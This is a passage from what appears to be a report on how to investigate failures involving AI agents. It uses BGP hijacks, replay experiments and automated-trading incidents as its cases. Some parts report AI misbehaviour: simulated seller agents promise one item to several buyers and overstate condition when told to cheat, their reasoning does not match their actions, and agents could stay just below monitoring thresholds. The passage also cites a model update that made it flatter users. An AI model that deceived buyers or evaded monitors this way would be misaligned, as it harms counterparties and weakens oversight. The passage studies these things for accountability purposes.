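Madory (2026), in *When Local Blocks Go Global*, calls the incident both intentional and accidental, because Rcom meant to divert Indian traffic but probably didn't mean to export the route. One of the main false routes reached only 1.6% of the sources that Kentik, Madory's company, monitors, probably because most international carriers use origin validation and Telegram had published authorizations for its addresses.

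Bhatia (2026), in *Telegram prefixes hijack by Rcom AS18101*, adds that a deliberate attacker would have left Telegram's number at the end of the path so that the route would pass origin validation. This argument is good but not conclusive. *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (BGPKIT, 2026) describes a campaign against Chinese carriers that began the same month, in which the hijackers first announced the carriers' addresses as their own and began to forge paths only in July. But those hijackers had less reason to hide, because the carriers had published no authorizations for those blocks. Telegram had published authorizations, so Bhatia's argument is stronger in its case.

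Rcom's later behavior is harder to explain as a mistake. Telegram regained its traffic by announcing smaller address ranges, and at 16:14 UTC Rcom began announcing those as well. Madory takes this as proof that the diversion was intentional. Rcom's response doesn't show whom it wanted to cut off, because Telegram's new announcements would also have undermined the blocking of Telegram inside India.

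Other Indian networks soon announced Telegram's addresses too. In *Telegram BGP hijack due to weird blackholing config* (2026), Bhatia tested router settings in a laboratory and concluded that these networks had probably reused a defense against floods of traffic. An operator under attack announces its own addresses with a request to discard traffic to them. A network that uses the same settings to block Telegram's addresses also announces the block to neighboring networks. The test makes an accident more plausible but doesn't establish what Rcom did. An explanation from Rcom, or its router settings, would be better evidence.

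Proof that a hijack was malicious tends to come from outside the routing data. In August 2026 somebody hijacked addresses of the software company Softaculous intermittently over about 33 hours. The route passed origin validation, according to Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware*. Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026), the company's own statement, reports that the attacker obtained a valid security certificate for its domains and delivered a malicious software update, neither of which could result from a mistyped list of addresses.

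### What the collectors miss

Alfroy and colleagues report that RIS and RouteViews receive routes from only 1.1% of all networks and 5.9% of those that carry traffic for others. In 2023, only 32% of the connected routers sent a complete routing table. *Measuring Internet Routing from the Most Valuable Points* (2024) notes that large, central networks are also more likely to volunteer their routes.

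Nobody can count the hijacks that no collector saw, so Alfroy and colleagues simulated hijacks in which the attacker's network number appeared next to the true owner's in the path. A median of 24% of these hijacks went unseen when collectors were connected to 1% of the networks, compared with 4% when they were connected to half. The researchers chose the connected networks and the attackers at random. Real collectors may do better because they are connected to more central networks, or worse against an attacker who knows where they are.

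More data should help. At RIPE 90, a 2025 meeting of network operators, the team behind a newer archive, bgproutes.io, reported pooling data from over 5,000 routers.

Announcements also give little information about traffic. RIPE NCC could not tell how many sites had lost access to YouTube. When a submarine cable failed off Pakistan on November 18, 2026, web traffic in the country fell by up to 36%, but the number of visible prefixes barely changed, according to BGPKIT's *What BGP shows during the 2026-11-18 SMW5 cable fault* (2026). Other outside observers can fill some of this gap. OONI, which measures internet censorship, tested connections to Telegram from inside India and found that a few networks were blocking it by interfering with encrypted connections, which a route collector can't detect.

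Investigators can also miss evidence in a good archive by searching it too narrowly. When BGPKIT first searched for the campaign against the Chinese carriers, it checked for the hijackers' numbers only at the end of the path, and the campaign seemed to end on July 7. A search for the same numbers anywhere in the path showed activity until October 14.

### Outside observers for agents

Collectors at 1% of networks are useful because routes spread. A harmful route usually has to reach many networks to do much harm, so some collector will probably receive a copy. An agent's order, by contrast, goes to one supplier, so an observer who saw a random 1% of orders would have a 1% chance of seeing the one for 100 pallets. Companies would have good reasons to object even to that much observation.

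The comparison with internet routing works better for things that many agents share, such as tools, models and agent cards. Outsiders could monitor these without reading anybody's orders, and much of the purchasing error began with them.

| Possible observer | What it could have recorded that morning | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of agents | The supplier's agent card and its signing key | Which agent took the order |
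| Shared tool directory | The stock tool's new version and, with a test call, its new unit | The answer the buyer received |
| Monitor of model hosts | That the buyer's usual model was failing | Which model answered the buyer |
| Marketplace | The order and its acceptance, dated by one clock | The shortage of 100 crates |

The test call is needed because the tool's description did not change that night. To detect the new unit, the directory would need a test account with a fixed shortage of, say, 10 pallets, and would have to query that shortage every hour. The first response of "100 crates" would date the change to within an hour, even if the operator had kept no record of it. The npm registry already does part of this for downloadable software by recording publication dates, as it did for `postmark-mcp`.

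Tool operators would need a reason to take part. Network operators originally sent routing data to the collectors because they wanted to know how others reached them, and a tool operator might want to learn that its tool had stopped working for customers. A directory could also require test access as a condition of being listed. An operator could still recognize the test account and treat it differently, so the directory's record would be good evidence of honest mistakes but weaker evidence against a dishonest operator.

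Unlike a route collector, a marketplace takes part in the trade, earns money from it and reads private orders. But it could notice patterns across buyers that no single buyer can see. If several buyers ordered ten times their usual quantity on the same morning, the marketplace could ask what they had in common, and the buyers might discover that they all used the same stock tool.

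## Finding the cause by replay and comparison

Even a complete record of the purchasing error would not show whether the new unit, the fallback model or the two together caused the order. Tests on failed agent runs confirm that it is hard to find a cause by reading a trace, even a complete one.

### How well models find the decisive step

The best-known of these tests, Who&When, dates from 2025 and contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. According to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), 58 of the runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team, and 126 from teams that software put together. Experts agreed over several rounds on each run's *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. A model must read the log and name the agent and step responsible. The best scores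 in the original study were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than guessing.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, have a model map which steps used the results of earlier ones before it picks a culprit. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, have a model check whether each step used its information correctly. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, trained a small model for the job together with the software around it, while Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, also tried simply asking recent commercial models. These are the highest scores in the five papers, all from October 2026:

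| Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all 184 | 72.3% (Deng and colleagues) | 52.7% (Deng and colleagues) |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | 82.1% (Zheng and colleagues) | 39.3% (Zheng and colleagues) |
| Who&When, software-built teams | 68.8% (an earlier method that Liao and colleagues list) | 54.0% (Guo and colleagues) |
| TraceElephant | 70.8% (Su and colleagues) | 38.4% (Su and colleagues) |
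| Who&When Pro, sample of 300 | 85.4%, on 89 of them (Deng and colleagues) | 80.3% (Deng and colleagues) |

The 82.1% and 39.3% come from two different models, Anthropic's Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. They were probably measured on only 28 runs, since every score that Zheng and colleagues give for Magentic-One is a multiple of 1/28. Liao and colleagues reached 74.1% and 32.8% on all 58 Magentic-One runs.

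The last row looks much better, but its failures are artificial. To create each failure in *Who&When Pro*, researchers replayed a successful run exactly up to some step, injected one error there and let the run continue. They made 12,326 failures this way. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the errors that turned a success into a failure, so the cause is known from an experiment rather than from expert opinion.

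Injected errors can be easy to spot from their wording alone. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, built a simple word-based classifier that is given one step's reasoning at a time, so it can't compare steps. It found the error in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the agent systems in *Who&When Pro*. GPT-4.1, given whole runs from one of those systems, found only 58.8%. On a different benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7% of injected errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. A high score on injected errors therefore doesn't show that a method can identify what caused a failure.

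Guo and colleagues removed some data fields that gave away the injected error, and still found the faulty step in 80.9% of Magentic-One runs. When Magentic-One failed naturally, they found the faulty step in 31.0% of runs. Run length explains part of this gap, because their score on injected errors fell to 56.1% in runs with more than seven agent steps. The result for natural failures is the better guide for an investigator who has a long log of a real failure.

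All these tests also assume a complete log from one owner. The five companies in the purchasing error would first have to combine their records into such a log, and it might still lack the tool operator's release notes.

A judge with a perfect score on these benchmarks would still miss part of this case. The benchmarks test whether a judge can find the earliest *mistake*, which here is the step at which the buyer's agent chose 100 pallets. The judge would not mention the new unit, because the stock tool's answer of "100 crates" was correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an agent is sometimes the wrong thing to look for.

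The definition of a decisive error also assumes that the run would have succeeded if the mistake had been corrected. Most of these methods never test that assumption. Liao and colleagues rerun nothing and have a model judge whether a repair would have worked, a judgment the experts behind Who&When made themselves. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that the alternative has to actually be run. A model can help list possible causes, but somebody then has to rerun the steps to test them.

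### Replaying the order

In a replay, the investigator reruns a recorded step with its original inputs, either unchanged or with one thing altered, and counts how often the failure recurs. For the purchasing error, the step begins when the buyer's software sends the model its instructions, the task history and the tool's answer, and ends when the agent writes the order. The investigator should define failure before starting, in this case as any order that doesn't come to 100 crates.

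Thousands of details could matter, so investigators should start with whatever changed since the last good order. In this case, the tool's unit changed and, according to the router's records, so did the model.

The surrounding software is worth ruling out first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends checking the execution environment before blaming an agent. The buyer can run the model's saved reply through its ordering software again. If the software changes "10 pallets" in the reply to 100, the buyer doesn't need to test any model.

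The investigator next runs unaltered replays. Suppose 50 replays of the morning's inputs with the fallback model produce a wrong order 31 times. The failure recurs, but the other 19 replays come out right although nobody has repaired anything. An engineer who changes a setting, reruns the step once and sees a correct order has learned very little, because there was a 38% chance of that anyway. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a method, ReplayRCA, that addresses this by pairing each altered action with a placebo, a rerun of the original action from the same restored state.

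If a failure recurs in 2% of replays, an investigator needs about 150 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If 50 replays produce no failure, the investigator can't tell whether the failure is rare or the replay lacks some condition that was present during the incident.

### When the original can't be repeated

A replay differs from the original event in several ways, and the investigator has to find a substitute for whatever is missing.

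The simplest reason two runs differ is chance, since a hosted model's answers can vary even with sampling randomness turned off. Comparing failure rates over many runs largely solves this problem. The investigator should alternate between the conditions being compared instead of running one on Monday and the other on Friday, because the host might change something in between.

A retired model is a more serious problem. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include the exact model version, the temperature and the random seed. For severe incidents, they propose giving investigators secure access to the same version in the same runtime environment, if necessary on the developer's premises. An incident involving 900 surplus crates is unlikely to get such access, so the buyer should run its replays within days. If the host has already withdrawn the fallback model, testing its successor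 would only show how the successor behaves. If the model is open, the buyer could keep a copy of the weights, although its settings might differ from the host's.

Tools change too, but the buyer can play back recorded replies. It has saved both "10 pallets" and "100 crates", and can give either reply to any model without the tool operator's help. Playback fails if the agent makes a call that was never recorded. For example, it might ask the tool how many crates fit on a pallet. It is better to report such runs separately than to make up a reply. Tools that keep state, such as the contents of a shopping basket, must also be restored to their earlier state, which requires a record of it.

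The supplier may not want to take part, since replayed orders look like real ones and take time to cancel. A simulated supplier can take its place. A few lines of code that return the recorded acceptance are enough to find out why the agent asked for 100 pallets, because the agent made its mistake before the supplier answered. That code can't show whether the supplier's agent usually questions an order of that size. A language model playing the supplier wouldn't show this either, since its reaction would depend more on that model than on the supplier. Recorded replies also don't work when two agents keep reacting to each other, because changing one message would have changed all the later ones.

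The best substitute is a joint test environment where each company connects a test copy of its own system. The tool operator could run versions 5.1 and 5.2 side by side, and the supplier could accept orders marked as tests, and neither would have to hand over any code. Setting this up takes some negotiation, so it makes sense mainly for companies that trade often or for a failure that keeps coming back. Test copies can also differ from the live systems in ways nobody has noticed. Even if a restored run produces the same observations as before, that does not prove a repair would work, and *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* does not draw that conclusion from its own matches.

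### Four combinations

The purchasing error needs only recorded replies, two models and a simulated supplier. With two suspects there are four combinations, and the investigator runs each 50 times. The invented results are:

| Tool's answer | Model | Wrong orders out of 50 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10 pallets" (old) | Usual | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| "10 pallets" (old) | Fallback | 1 | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.10 |
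| "100 crates" (new) | Usual | 2 | 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
| "100 crates" (new) | Fallback | 31 | 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.74 |

The intervals (calculated with Wilson's method, which also works for small counts) show how far the true rates could plausibly lie from the observed ones. The first three intervals overlap so much that the differences between those rates could easily be due to chance, but the fourth is far from the rest.

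If the two changes simply added up, the buyer could expect a failure rate of about 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06 with both of them, or 3 wrong orders in 50. The *interaction term* measures how much the real rate exceeds this. It takes the rate with both changes, subtracts the rate with each change alone, and adds back the rate with neither:

0.62 − 0.04 − 0.02 + 0 = 0.56

So 28 of the 31 wrong orders go beyond what the separate effects would predict. The standard error of this figure is

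√(0.62 × 0.38/50 + 0.04 × 0.96/50 + 0.02 × 0.98/50) ≈ 0.077

and 1.96 standard errors either way give a range of 0.41 to 0.71. This formula treats the 0 out of 50 as a certain zero, which is too confident. Combining the intervals in the table instead gives 0.37 to 0.70. By either calculation, the interaction is much too large to be chance.

An investigator who skipped some combinations could easily reach the wrong conclusion. Starting from the old setup and making one change at a time would give 2 failures for the new unit and 1 for the fallback model, so both changes would look harmless. Starting from the failed setup and undoing one change at a time would make each change look like the whole cause. However, the number of combinations doubles with each suspected change, so five changes would need 32 combinations, or 1,600 runs at 50 each. With a long list, it is more practical to start from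 the failed setup, undo one change at a time, and then run all the combinations of the few changes that mattered.

These ranges account only for random variation in the replays, not for the possibility that the host has since updated the fallback model or that the saved inputs are incomplete.

One case suggests how hard it is to find interactions without such a test. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI suspected that several training changes that "had looked beneficial individually" may have caused the problem in combination. Although OpenAI owned the model, the data and the records, it could offer this only as a hypothesis. Testing combinations of training changes requires training a model for each one, which is far more expensive than replaying an order.

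### Two causes that both pass the "but for" test

Lawyers often ask whether the harm would have occurred *but for* a particular act. If it would not have, the act counts as a factual cause. The buyer can use the replays to apply this test to each change.

Out of 100 replays with both changes, one would expect about 62 wrong orders. With the old unit and the fallback model, one would expect 2. Even if those 2 would have gone wrong in any case, the other 60 needed the new unit. For a wrong order like the buyer's, the chance that it would not have happened but for the new unit is thus at least

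(0.62 − 0.02) / 0.62 ≈ 97%

and the chance that it would not have happened but for the fallback model is at least

(0.62 − 0.04) / 0.62 ≈ 94%

Both changes pass the test easily. The operator can truthfully say that the order would almost certainly have been right if the usual model had answered, and the router's provider can truthfully say that it would almost certainly have been right with the old unit. These claims don't contradict each other. The two percentages add up to 191%, so they can't be shares of the blame.

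The "but for" test also identifies other causes, which need not be faults. Without the shortage there would have been no order, and if the supplier's agent had asked about the quantity, somebody might have corrected it.

The test can also fail to identify any cause. Suppose that either change alone, the new unit or the fallback model, was enough to make the order go wrong every time. Removing just one of them would then leave the order wrong because of the other, so the test would identify neither as a cause, although at least one must have mattered. Investigators can avoid this error by reporting how often the order goes wrong with each combination of changes, including the one with neither change.

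### Dividing the blame

If the operator and the router's side have to share the cost, they need a further rule, because the four rates don't determine each side's share. A popular choice is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. Investigators calculate it by adding the changes one at a time, recording how much each raises the failure rate, and averaging each change's effect over all possible orders.

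If the new unit arrives first, it raises the rate from 0 to 0.04. If it arrives second, it raises the rate from 0.02 to 0.62. Its Shapley value is the average:

½ × [(0.04 − 0) + (0.62 − 0.02)] = 0.32

For the fallback model, the same calculation gives

½ × [(0.02 − 0) + (0.62 − 0.04)] = 0.30

The two shares add up to the full 0.62, with about 52% from the new unit and 48% from the fallback model. Each share is the effect of that change alone plus half of the interaction.

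The method's advantages are that the shares always add up to the total increase, a change that makes no difference in any combination gets nothing, and two changes with identical effects get identical shares. But halving the interaction is a convention, not a result of the replays. A rule that divided the increase in proportion to what each change did alone would assign two thirds of it to the new unit (0.04 against 0.02), based on only three wrong orders.

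The shares also depend on which factors are on the list. Suppose a simple comparison of units in the buyer's software would have stopped every wrong order. The missing check is then a third factor, and averaging over the six possible orderings of the factors gives it 35%, the new unit 33% and the fallback model 32%. The tool operator's share drops from 52% to 33% although the tool is the same. The buyer's share grows, and could reach two thirds if the buyer is also held responsible for allowing the fallback. Each party therefore has a reason to argue for adding other parties' omissions to the list.

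The starting point matters just as much, and this calculation treats the usual model and the old unit as normal. If the buyer had used the fallback model for months, only the unit would have changed that morning, and the calculation would attribute the entire rise from 0.02 to 0.62 to that change. What counts as normal depends on expectations and contracts.

The failure rates also don't account for what anyone had promised. If a contract required the tool operator to give a week's notice of any change to its answers, a judge could reasonably make the operator pay for everything. But the buyer might instead have accepted in writing that answers can change without notice. An investigator should report the four rates with their intervals and leave the choice of rule to whoever decides on responsibility. If someone making that decision asks for Shapley shares, the report should list the factors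 and the starting point next to the percentages, so that others can recalculate the shares using their own factors and starting point.

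## When no participant was at fault: lessons from automated trading

Replaying the purchasing error worked because the investigator could rerun one decision and hold everything else fixed. That is much harder when harm builds up over many rounds, with each participant responding to what the others just did. Such harm can arise even if every participant follows its own rules exactly.

Suppose the order for 100 pallets had wider effects. Suppliers' agents raise their prices when orders jump, and other buyers' agents take rising prices as a sign of shortage and order early. If every 100 extra crates lead other buyers to order another 80, the 900 surplus crates grow to

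900 + 720 + 576 + … = 900 / (1 − 0.8) = 4,500

extra crates. If the response were 50 crates instead of 80, the total would be 1,800. At 100 or more, orders would keep growing until something stopped them. The other buyers would find no error in their own logs. The size of the damage would depend mostly on the strength of the response, which nobody's log contains.

### The Amazon book

In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 book that was out of print. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54, but each of the two new copies cost over $1.7 million. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes watching the two prices and dividing one by the other until a pattern emerged. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook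 set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. Starting from $100, this takes

ln(23,698,655.93 / 100) / ln(1.268429) ≈ 52

rounds, or about seven and a half weeks at one round a day. Nobody knows the true starting price, but it hardly matters, since starting from $50 would add only three rounds.

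Anyone can check the rule against the prices that Eisen recorded. The calculation below starts from profnath's price on the first day:

| Seller | Calculation | Price |
|---|---|---|
| profnath | Recorded by Eisen | $1,730,045.91 |
| bordeebook | × 1.270589 | $2,198,177.30 |
| profnath | × 0.9983 | $2,194,440.40 |
| bordeebook | × 1.270589 | $2,788,231.84 |
| profnath | × 0.9983 | $2,783,491.84 |
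| bordeebook | × 1.270589 | $3,536,674.11 |

Eisen saw a price of $3,536,675.57 at the end of the second day. Rounding the two factors could easily cause the $1.46 difference.

The sellers' own logs would have contained the same numbers and no errors. Every day profnath's software priced its copy slightly below bordeebook's, and bordeebook's software priced its copy 27% above profnath's, as their rules required. Investigators would also have found no decisive error, because skipping any one of the roughly 104 price changes would only have delayed the rise. Changing either seller's rule would have prevented it. If bordeebook's markup had been less than 0.17%, for example, the prices would have drifted down. If either seller had kept its price fixed, the other would have changed its price once and stopped.

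Both sellers could be faulted for not setting a maximum price. Eisen also points out the missing check, and adding one would have been the sensible repair. But each rule would have been harmless alongside most other sellers' rules, so a seller who tested its software alone would probably not have noticed the problem.

Eisen could infer the pricing rules from public prices, but not the reasons for them. He guesses that profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest, while bordeebook had none and planned to buy one elsewhere if somebody ordered it. On April 19 profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. The ratio was the same as before, so bordeebook's rule was apparently still running, and presumably only profnath's price had been changed by a person.

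### Twelve minutes in the US Treasury market

Eisen had an easy case, with two sellers, constant rules and hours between price changes. Investigators had a much harder one after October 15, 2014, when the price of US government bonds shot up and fell back between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. without any apparent news. The yield on the 10-year bond, which falls when its price rises, dropped from 2.02% to 1.86% in about six minutes and was back at 1.99% five minutes later.

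The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015) is a joint report by staff of five US agencies. Two bond trading platforms and the main futures exchange gave them records of orders and trades, timestamped to the millisecond or finer and with identifiers for the firms. Few investigators of AI agents could hope for such data. For comparison, staff obtained the same records for 16 other days, 4 volatile and 12 calm.

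With these data they could test the usual suspects:

| Possible cause | What staff found |
|---|---|
| News | Weak retail sales figures at 8:30 would normally have lowered the yield by about 0.02 percentage points. It fell by 0.11 in 25 minutes, but the sharpest move came an hour later |
| One huge or mistaken order | The large orders were no bigger than on other days and did not directly coincide with big price moves |
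| Investors changing their positions | Only modest net changes during the 12 minutes |
| Automated trading firms withdrawing | They kept trading and quoting, but offered smaller quantities |
| Firms trading with themselves | Up to 14.9% of trading in the 10-year bond, compared with 5.6% on the comparison days. Effect unknown |
| Delays at the futures exchange | A burst of cancellations slowed the processing of orders. Effect unknown |

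Staff also found that the market was fragile when the 12 minutes began. From 9:30 to 9:45, firms were offering to buy or sell about a fifth of the usual quantity of 10-year bonds. Banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and for short periods they offered few or no bonds for sale.

They concluded that "no single cause is apparent in the data", which is reasonable given the findings. Firms usually offer less when prices move quickly, and the next order then moves the price further. The records show both happening, but not how much of the move each accounts for. The data also left out trades between banks and their customers, as well as interest-rate swaps and options. Some traders suspected that banks protecting themselves against losses on options had made the move worse.

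The U.S. Department of the Treasury report does not clear everyone, because staff expressly made no finding on whether the firms' trades with themselves were legal. Research on that day continued for years, and *Retrospective* (Harkrader and Puglia, 2020) examined what had happened in the market for mortgage-backed securities. Despite detailed records, people still disagreed years after the US stock market crash of May 6, 2010, about how much to blame one large automated sell order, high-speed traders, or a man whom US authorities charged in 2015 with placing orders he meant to cancel.

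### Why complete records may not be enough

Small differences in timing can change what everyone does next. The futures exchange showed traders only the ten best prices on each side. At about 9:39, the rising price brought some large sell orders into view, and the price began to fall. Most of these orders never traded, so if they did cause the fall, an investigator who looked only at trades would miss the reason. If the price had stopped slightly lower, traders would never have seen the orders. Accurate clocks help investigators establish the sequence of events, but not what a different sequence would have led to.

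Records of orders also don't contain the strategies behind them. Staff could distinguish programs that offered to trade with anyone from programs that bought as prices rose, but they could not see the programs' rules. Prices were rising that morning while sellers were disappearing, so a program that bought because of one could have placed the same orders as a program that bought because of the other. Eisen, by contrast, could work out a rule because the ratio never changed.

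Each order was a response to earlier orders and a signal for later ones, so the "but for" test may not identify any single order as a cause, just as it would not for the 104 price changes at Amazon.

Nobody can rerun the whole market with one thing changed to find out what would have happened otherwise, because nobody can restore all the firms, their holdings and their expectations. The comparison days were the closest substitute. They helped staff avoid a false lead. Automated firms accounted for more than half of trading over the whole day, which looked striking, but their share was about the same on other days. The comparison days also had different news and prices, so the comparison can show what was unusual but not how much it mattered.

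### What language-model agents make harder or easier

Some of these obstacles are worse with language-model agents. An exchange has every order in one database, but two agents that bargain over A2A leave their messages on two companies' servers. Models also change and their replies vary, so an investigator has to estimate probabilities from many cases instead of calculating a ratio like 1.270589.

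Timing still matters, even though agents act in seconds rather than milliseconds. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), customers' agents searched for, negotiated with and paid businesses' agents in a simulated market. All the models strongly favored the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as quality. An investigator asking why an agent chose a bad supplier should therefore check which offer arrived first.

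Agents also help investigators because they often produce readable reasoning and because researchers can copy a simulated market and run it again. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used both advantages in *BazaarBench*. They ran three second-hand markets with 100 agents each for 30 simulated days and saved their state. From there, they ran each market for another week, with five models taking turns controlling the same 20 agents. Each model did this under ordinary instructions, under deadlines, and under instructions to cheat, which made 45 reruns.

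A common failure was promising one item to several buyers. The tested agents attempted this with 71 items under ordinary instructions and 107 under deadlines. Each negotiation could look reasonable by itself, and no buyer could see the others' negotiations. The seller was at fault, but an investigator needs more than one of the conversations to find the mistake. The simulated platform contributed by not reserving an item once a seller had accepted an offer.

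The agents' reasoning was a poor predictor of these double promises. In the original market that ran on GPT-5.5, agents considered making a double promise for 84 items but attempted it for 150. They also considered overstating an item's condition 70 times but never did it. Reasoning seems more useful for finding deliberate cheating. When told to cheat, GPT-5.4 considered overstating the condition of 1,025 items and attempted it for 677.

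Wang and colleagues ran each of the 45 combinations only once. They estimated uncertainty by resampling agents as if the agents were independent, but agents in the same market affect each other, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

### Price spirals and failed bargains

The Amazon prices rose because the two factors multiplied to more than 1. If they multiply to less than 1, prices spiral downward. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) found such a spiral among five simulated firms that sold the same product for up to 365 days. Each firm started with $500, paid $1 per unit and had fixed costs of $2 a day. Every customer compared three firms and bought from the cheapest.

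When Gemini 3 Flash ran the firms, they undercut each other until they were selling below cost, and 13 of 15 (87%) went bankrupt. The surviving firm then charged 3.42 times the cost. With GPT 5.4, 10 of 15 (67%) went bankrupt, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6, none of the 15 did. These totals cover three runs per model.

Outcomes were worse when customers could compare more prices. When they could see all five, over 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even if all five firms had instructions to keep their prices above cost. Karten and colleagues attribute this to more aggressive undercutting. They may be right, but firms could also fail without anyone selling below cost. If every customer buys from the cheapest firm, the others sell nothing, and a firm with no sales would use up its $500 on fixed costs in 250 days.

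Harm can also come from trades that never happen. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated an economics experiment from 1962 with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, each of whom knew only their own limit. In theory, six trades at about $2.00 produce the greatest total gain. The researchers ran the experiment ten times with each model. These are the results for the fifth and last round:

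| Traders | Trades | Average price | Typical distance from $2.00 | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 1962 | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |

The GPT-5.4 agents often improved their offers by one cent at a time and never reached a deal. Each step was a defensible way to try to get a better price. An investigator would find no bad trades in the records, because the problem was that trades did not happen.

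These simulated markets show that agents can together produce bad results without an attacker or a broken tool, and that the result can depend heavily on the model. The markets are small and simple, and they don't show how often such failures happen in real trade.

### Monitoring the whole population

If no single step caused the harm, investigators may learn more by looking for patterns across all participants. Reid and colleagues describe a *population-scale monitoring gap*, in which a company can see everything its own agents do but not the wider pattern they are part of. They suggest that participants share monitoring for signs such as synchronized price changes.

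Monitoring can stop harm before anyone understands its cause. Suppose Amazon had flagged every new book that cost over $10,000. If the fly book's price started at $100, it would have passed that limit after 20 rounds, about 32 days before its peak, and Amazon would not have needed to know either seller's pricing rule.

Inferring the cause from a pattern is much harder. A regulator who saw Gemini's average price of $2.24 in a market with a competitive price of $2.00 might suspect the sellers of colluding. Struski and colleagues warn against this inference because their agents often failed to reach the competitive price anyway. Reading the agents' reasoning could help distinguish collusion from such a failure, though agents may also settle on high prices without saying so.

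Someone also has to be able to see the pattern. The company running a marketplace can, but Reid and colleagues point out that open environments have no such platform. Companies in those environments could pool their data, but sellers could use the pooled data to coordinate prices, so a neutral operator should hold it and publish only alerts. The operator would have to keep its exact alert thresholds secret, or agents could learn to stay just below them.

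### Simulation in place of a second run

Investigators can rerun a simulated population of agents as often as they like. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how language models trade, then simulated a market with agents that made the same decisions. Without any attacker, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash the size of the 2010 flash crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Automatic trading halts and strict loss limits outside the model removed this effect.

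This kind of result can help a regulator decide which rule to change, even if no step in the original event was decisive. It is weak evidence about who should pay for one company's loss, because showing that such agents can deepen a crash does not show that they deepened a particular one.

The results also depend on assumptions that are hard to check. In the example of the surplus crates, raising the response from 80 to 90 crates per 100 would double the total from 4,500 to 9,000, and an investigator could easily misjudge the response by that much. The choice of model matters too. An investigator who simulated the five firms with Claude Sonnet 4.6 would conclude that the market was safe, but would conclude the opposite with Gemini 3 Flash.

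The investigator often won't know which models and instructions the other companies used and will have to guess. A joint test environment would avoid much of the guessing, but the agents and the market around them may have changed since the incident.

A few simulation runs are also weak evidence. If a simulated market crashes in three runs out of three, the true crash rate could still be as low as 37%, since at that rate three crashes in a row would happen about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Counting the 15 firms in those runs as 15 independent results would be misleading, because one firm's bankruptcy affects the others.

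An investigator should therefore run the simulation many times under a range of plausible assumptions and report the range of results. The simulation should also reproduce events that were not used to build it. A simulation of the Treasury market that produced the price swing of October 15 would be much more convincing if it also produced no such swing on the 12 calm comparison days.
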